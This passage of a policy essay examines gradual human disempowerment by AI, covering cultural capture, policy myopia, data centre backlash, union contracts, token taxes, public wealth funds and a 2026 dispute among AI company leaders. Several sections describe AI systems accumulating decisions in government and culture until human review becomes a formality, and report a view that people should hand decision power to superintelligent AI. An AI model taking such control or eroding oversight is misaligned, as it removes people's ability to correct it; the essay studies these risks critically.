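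Cultural change may be harder to notice than a lost job. *Memetic Capture* describes how AI could take over producing stories and ideas, choosing which ones spread, and talking with people as they form their opinions. Someone who gradually comes to prefer an AI companion to friends may feel no loss, because the preferences she would use to judge the change have changed too. The paper concludes that consumer boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough, because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong.

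This argument would be impossible to refute if it treated people's contentment as evidence of harm. Researchers could test it by asking people now which changes they would regret, then comparing heavy and light AI users over several years. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average, which fits the argument, but a backlash against AI has grown in the United States while its use has spread.

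Governments may also neglect slow problems because urgent ones take their attention. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this neglect could become permanent. Each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work, and officials hand more decisions to AI because it is faster. Eventually nobody has the skill or standing to challenge those decisions, and the AI keeps applying values that people have abandoned.

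In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing that important problems get attention delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. The dates come from a model of imagined future governments, so they are weak evidence about real ones. Governments do sometimes act on slow, invisible problems. In 1987 they agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although it helped that industry could develop substitutes.

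### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is a good test of Jedlička's view because people have noticed a harm and acted on it. American local governments passed 173 temporary bans on data centres in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026).

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, the figures were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The totals include delayed projects that companies may still build. Data Center Watch also sells reports on the subject.

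On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions, and places that vote on data centres probably have unusually strong opposition to them. However, polls suggest that opposition is widespread. A TechRadar headline puts national opposition to local AI data centres at 59% (*59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*). In Ohio, a university poll found that 71% of people supported a temporary ban on new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his successful campaign for one of the state's Senate seats.

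State governments have responded too. Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for large data centres for up to a year. In WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, her office promised rules to stop residents paying for the power lines and other infrastructure that data centres need, and said it would try to repeal data centres' sales tax exemptions.

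But construction has not slowed much overall. Davis and Olson cite an estimate that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in the United States in 2027, with nearly half of it already at an advanced stage of construction. Fifty gigawatts is slightly more than the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2024. New York's order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt. Obando (2026) reports in *Data center contractors learn to live with the backlash* that contractors said the scrutiny had done little to reduce demand.

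The November elections may change this, but the likely compromise would not stop AI from replacing workers. An expert quoted in *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) expects rules on water and electricity costs to ease local concerns and ultimately help developers. Such rules would be a real success against resource displacement, but they would not help a local accountant whose employer replaces her with AI running in another state.

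### Unions and the law

Workers have won some limits on role displacement. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from crediting AI as a writer. Video game performers ended a strike of nearly a year in 2025 with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Performers can withdraw consent for new material during a strike, so companies cannot use the replicas to replace them while they are out.

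In February 2025, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Politicians can also protect a role. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, although therapists may still use it for administrative work.

These cases support Jedlička, but all the unions involved negotiated while employers still needed their members. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. None of these contracts protects people who are never hired, and a lack of hiring appears to be the main way that young people in exposed occupations are losing work.

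### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

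Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

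The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car but less clear for a tax office, where AI could assess returns, choose whom to audit and draft new rules, each as a separate task. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of accumulation. The dispute suggests that people are debating the problem early, as Jedlička would expect. But the companies compete with one another, and they can say that humans should stay in charge without giving anything up.

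### Measuring and taxing AI's role

Researchers have proposed measurements to make gradual change visible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. *Memetic Capture* proposes an index of human influence on culture. The index is a weighted average of four scores for how much people create, how much they select what others see, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is.

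Such measures address role displacement, particularly the loss of influence. If any score fell by more than a set amount in a year, regulators would have to investigate. If the limit were 5 percentage points, a score could fall by 4 points a year, from 80% to 40% in a decade, without triggering this rule. The proposal also includes fixed warning levels, which would catch a slow decline if people chose them well. A bigger weakness is that records only show who signed a decision, so a minister who approves whatever AI recommends still counts as a human decision-maker.

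Taxes on AI use would replace some of the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies often charge for AI. For every $1 a customer spends on AI, a 10% tax would raise 10 cents for the government of the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. They want governments to introduce such taxes before governments come to depend on AI and lose their reason to care about citizens.

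A token tax addresses the income lost through role displacement, but it would be hard to collect. Companies could avoid it by misreporting how many tokens they process or by running freely available models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud providers check the counts, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback, but they acknowledge that neither method is ready. The United States has threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and it could do the same to countries that tax AI. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

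To replace American income and payroll taxes, the tax would also have to raise more than $4 trillion a year. A 10% token tax would raise that much only if taxable AI sales exceeded $40 trillion, more than the whole American economy now produces. The tax would not apply to AI that businesses buy to make other products, so it would do little to discourage them from replacing staff.

### Giving people a share of the proceeds

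Broad ownership of capital would give people income from machines that do their work. A government could build up a fund, as Norway did, or give every citizen shares. The income would address role displacement and help people pay for land or energy if demand from machines raised prices.

Building a large enough fund in time would be difficult. Norway's fund is supposed to provide about 3% of its value a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. At that rate, paying each of 340 million Americans $20,000 a year would require a fund of about $227 trillion, more than the total wealth of American households. AI might create that much new wealth, but the public would need a stake before prices rose. People would also depend on whoever managed the fund, and they could receive an income but have little influence over the companies they owned.

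A law could protect people who could not outbid machine owners by reserving enough farmland, water and electricity for everyone's basic needs. At 1,000 square metres per person, feeding eight billion people would take 8 million square kilometres, about 5% of the Earth's land. Protecting the climate would require a separate limit on waste heat.

Breaking the promise becomes more tempting as the land becomes more valuable. In the invented hectare example, a government would give up $19,500 a year to keep the land for food. British Columbia has restricted building on farmland since 1973, which shows that such rules can last for decades, but it has released some good land near its cities. The Plains nations' treaties gave much less protection, because those nations could not enforce them.

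### Keeping people in decisions

Sahoo would require human deliberation for some important decisions, even if AI could decide faster or better, because people lose the ability to govern if they never practise it. Sahoo would also give long-term institutions constitutionally protected budgets that nobody could spend on the latest crisis. *Memetic Capture* proposes citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery, with binding authority over what AI may do in culture. It would also require companies to get permission before releasing a new kind of system, so that people could judge it before it influenced them.

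These measures address the loss of influence that comes with role displacement, but a human decision can become a formality. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An hour for each would allow a real review, but the office would then need 50 officials to do the same work. Countries and companies in a close race would be reluctant to pay for them. Assemblies that met every 18 months would also struggle to keep up with new products.

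### Protecting industries that care for people

Critch's plan to strengthen industries that only people need, such as healthcare and farming, relies on those industries' self-interest. Their companies profit from serving people, so they have a reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well. Critch wants humanity to act like a special interest group and make sure these industries receive enough of the gains from AI to keep up with the rest of the economy.

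This could counter niche displacement by preserving services and surroundings designed for people. Healthcare is a promising place to start because it already makes up about 18% of American GDP. Critch co-founded a healthcare company, so he has a financial interest in this idea.

Industries need paying customers, so if people lose their wages and have no other income, hospitals and schools lose revenue just when people most need them as allies. The plan therefore works better alongside public funding or broad ownership. A healthcare company also makes money from treatment, so although it has a reason to keep patients alive, it doesn't always have a reason to keep them healthy.

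### Agreements between competitors

Agreements could reduce all three kinds of displacement, because a rival that accepts a tax, a limit on heat or a requirement for human review is not at a disadvantage if the others accept it too. An agreement can also reward countries for joining. The ozone treaty restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. *Memetic Capture* proposes a similar incentive for AI, in which systems that met one member country's cultural standards could also enter the other members' markets.

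The main weakness is that compliance is hard to check. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether managers in an office are really reviewing the AI's decisions. The gain from cheating might also be far larger than it was with refrigerants, especially if AI-run industry were doubling every few months. Rivals would then need to detect a violation almost at once.

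### Observations that would tell the two sides apart

Protests alone cannot settle the dispute, since both sides can expect some. Results would be more informative:

| What happens | Evidence that people can correct course | Evidence that they are losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments get more revenue from AI and less from wages | Policy still follows what voters want | Policy follows AI companies more and voters less |
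| AI becomes able to do a unionised job | The union keeps its protections in the next contract | Employers no longer need to offer them |
| More places restrict data centres | Construction slows, or owners pay the full cost | Construction moves elsewhere on the same terms |
| An AI system in a public office makes serious mistakes | Staff take the work back | Nobody remaining knows how to do it |
| A crisis strains the budget | Funding for long-term problems survives | Emergency spending absorbs it |
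| People use AI heavily for years | They still reject changes they once said they would regret | They stop objecting, while light users still do |

The last comparison would need care, because heavy users might stop objecting for the good reason that their fears had proved wrong.

The most direct test would be to compare what voters say they want with what governments do, before and after AI companies become major taxpayers. Ireland gives an early idea of what to look for. More than a quarter of its tax revenue comes from corporation tax, and ten companies pay over half of that. Its elections remain competitive, but its government spent years in court arguing that it should not have to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The government said it was defending the certainty of its tax system, which attracts employers. Ireland still needs its citizens' work, and a similar government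 that didn't need that work would be a much harder test.
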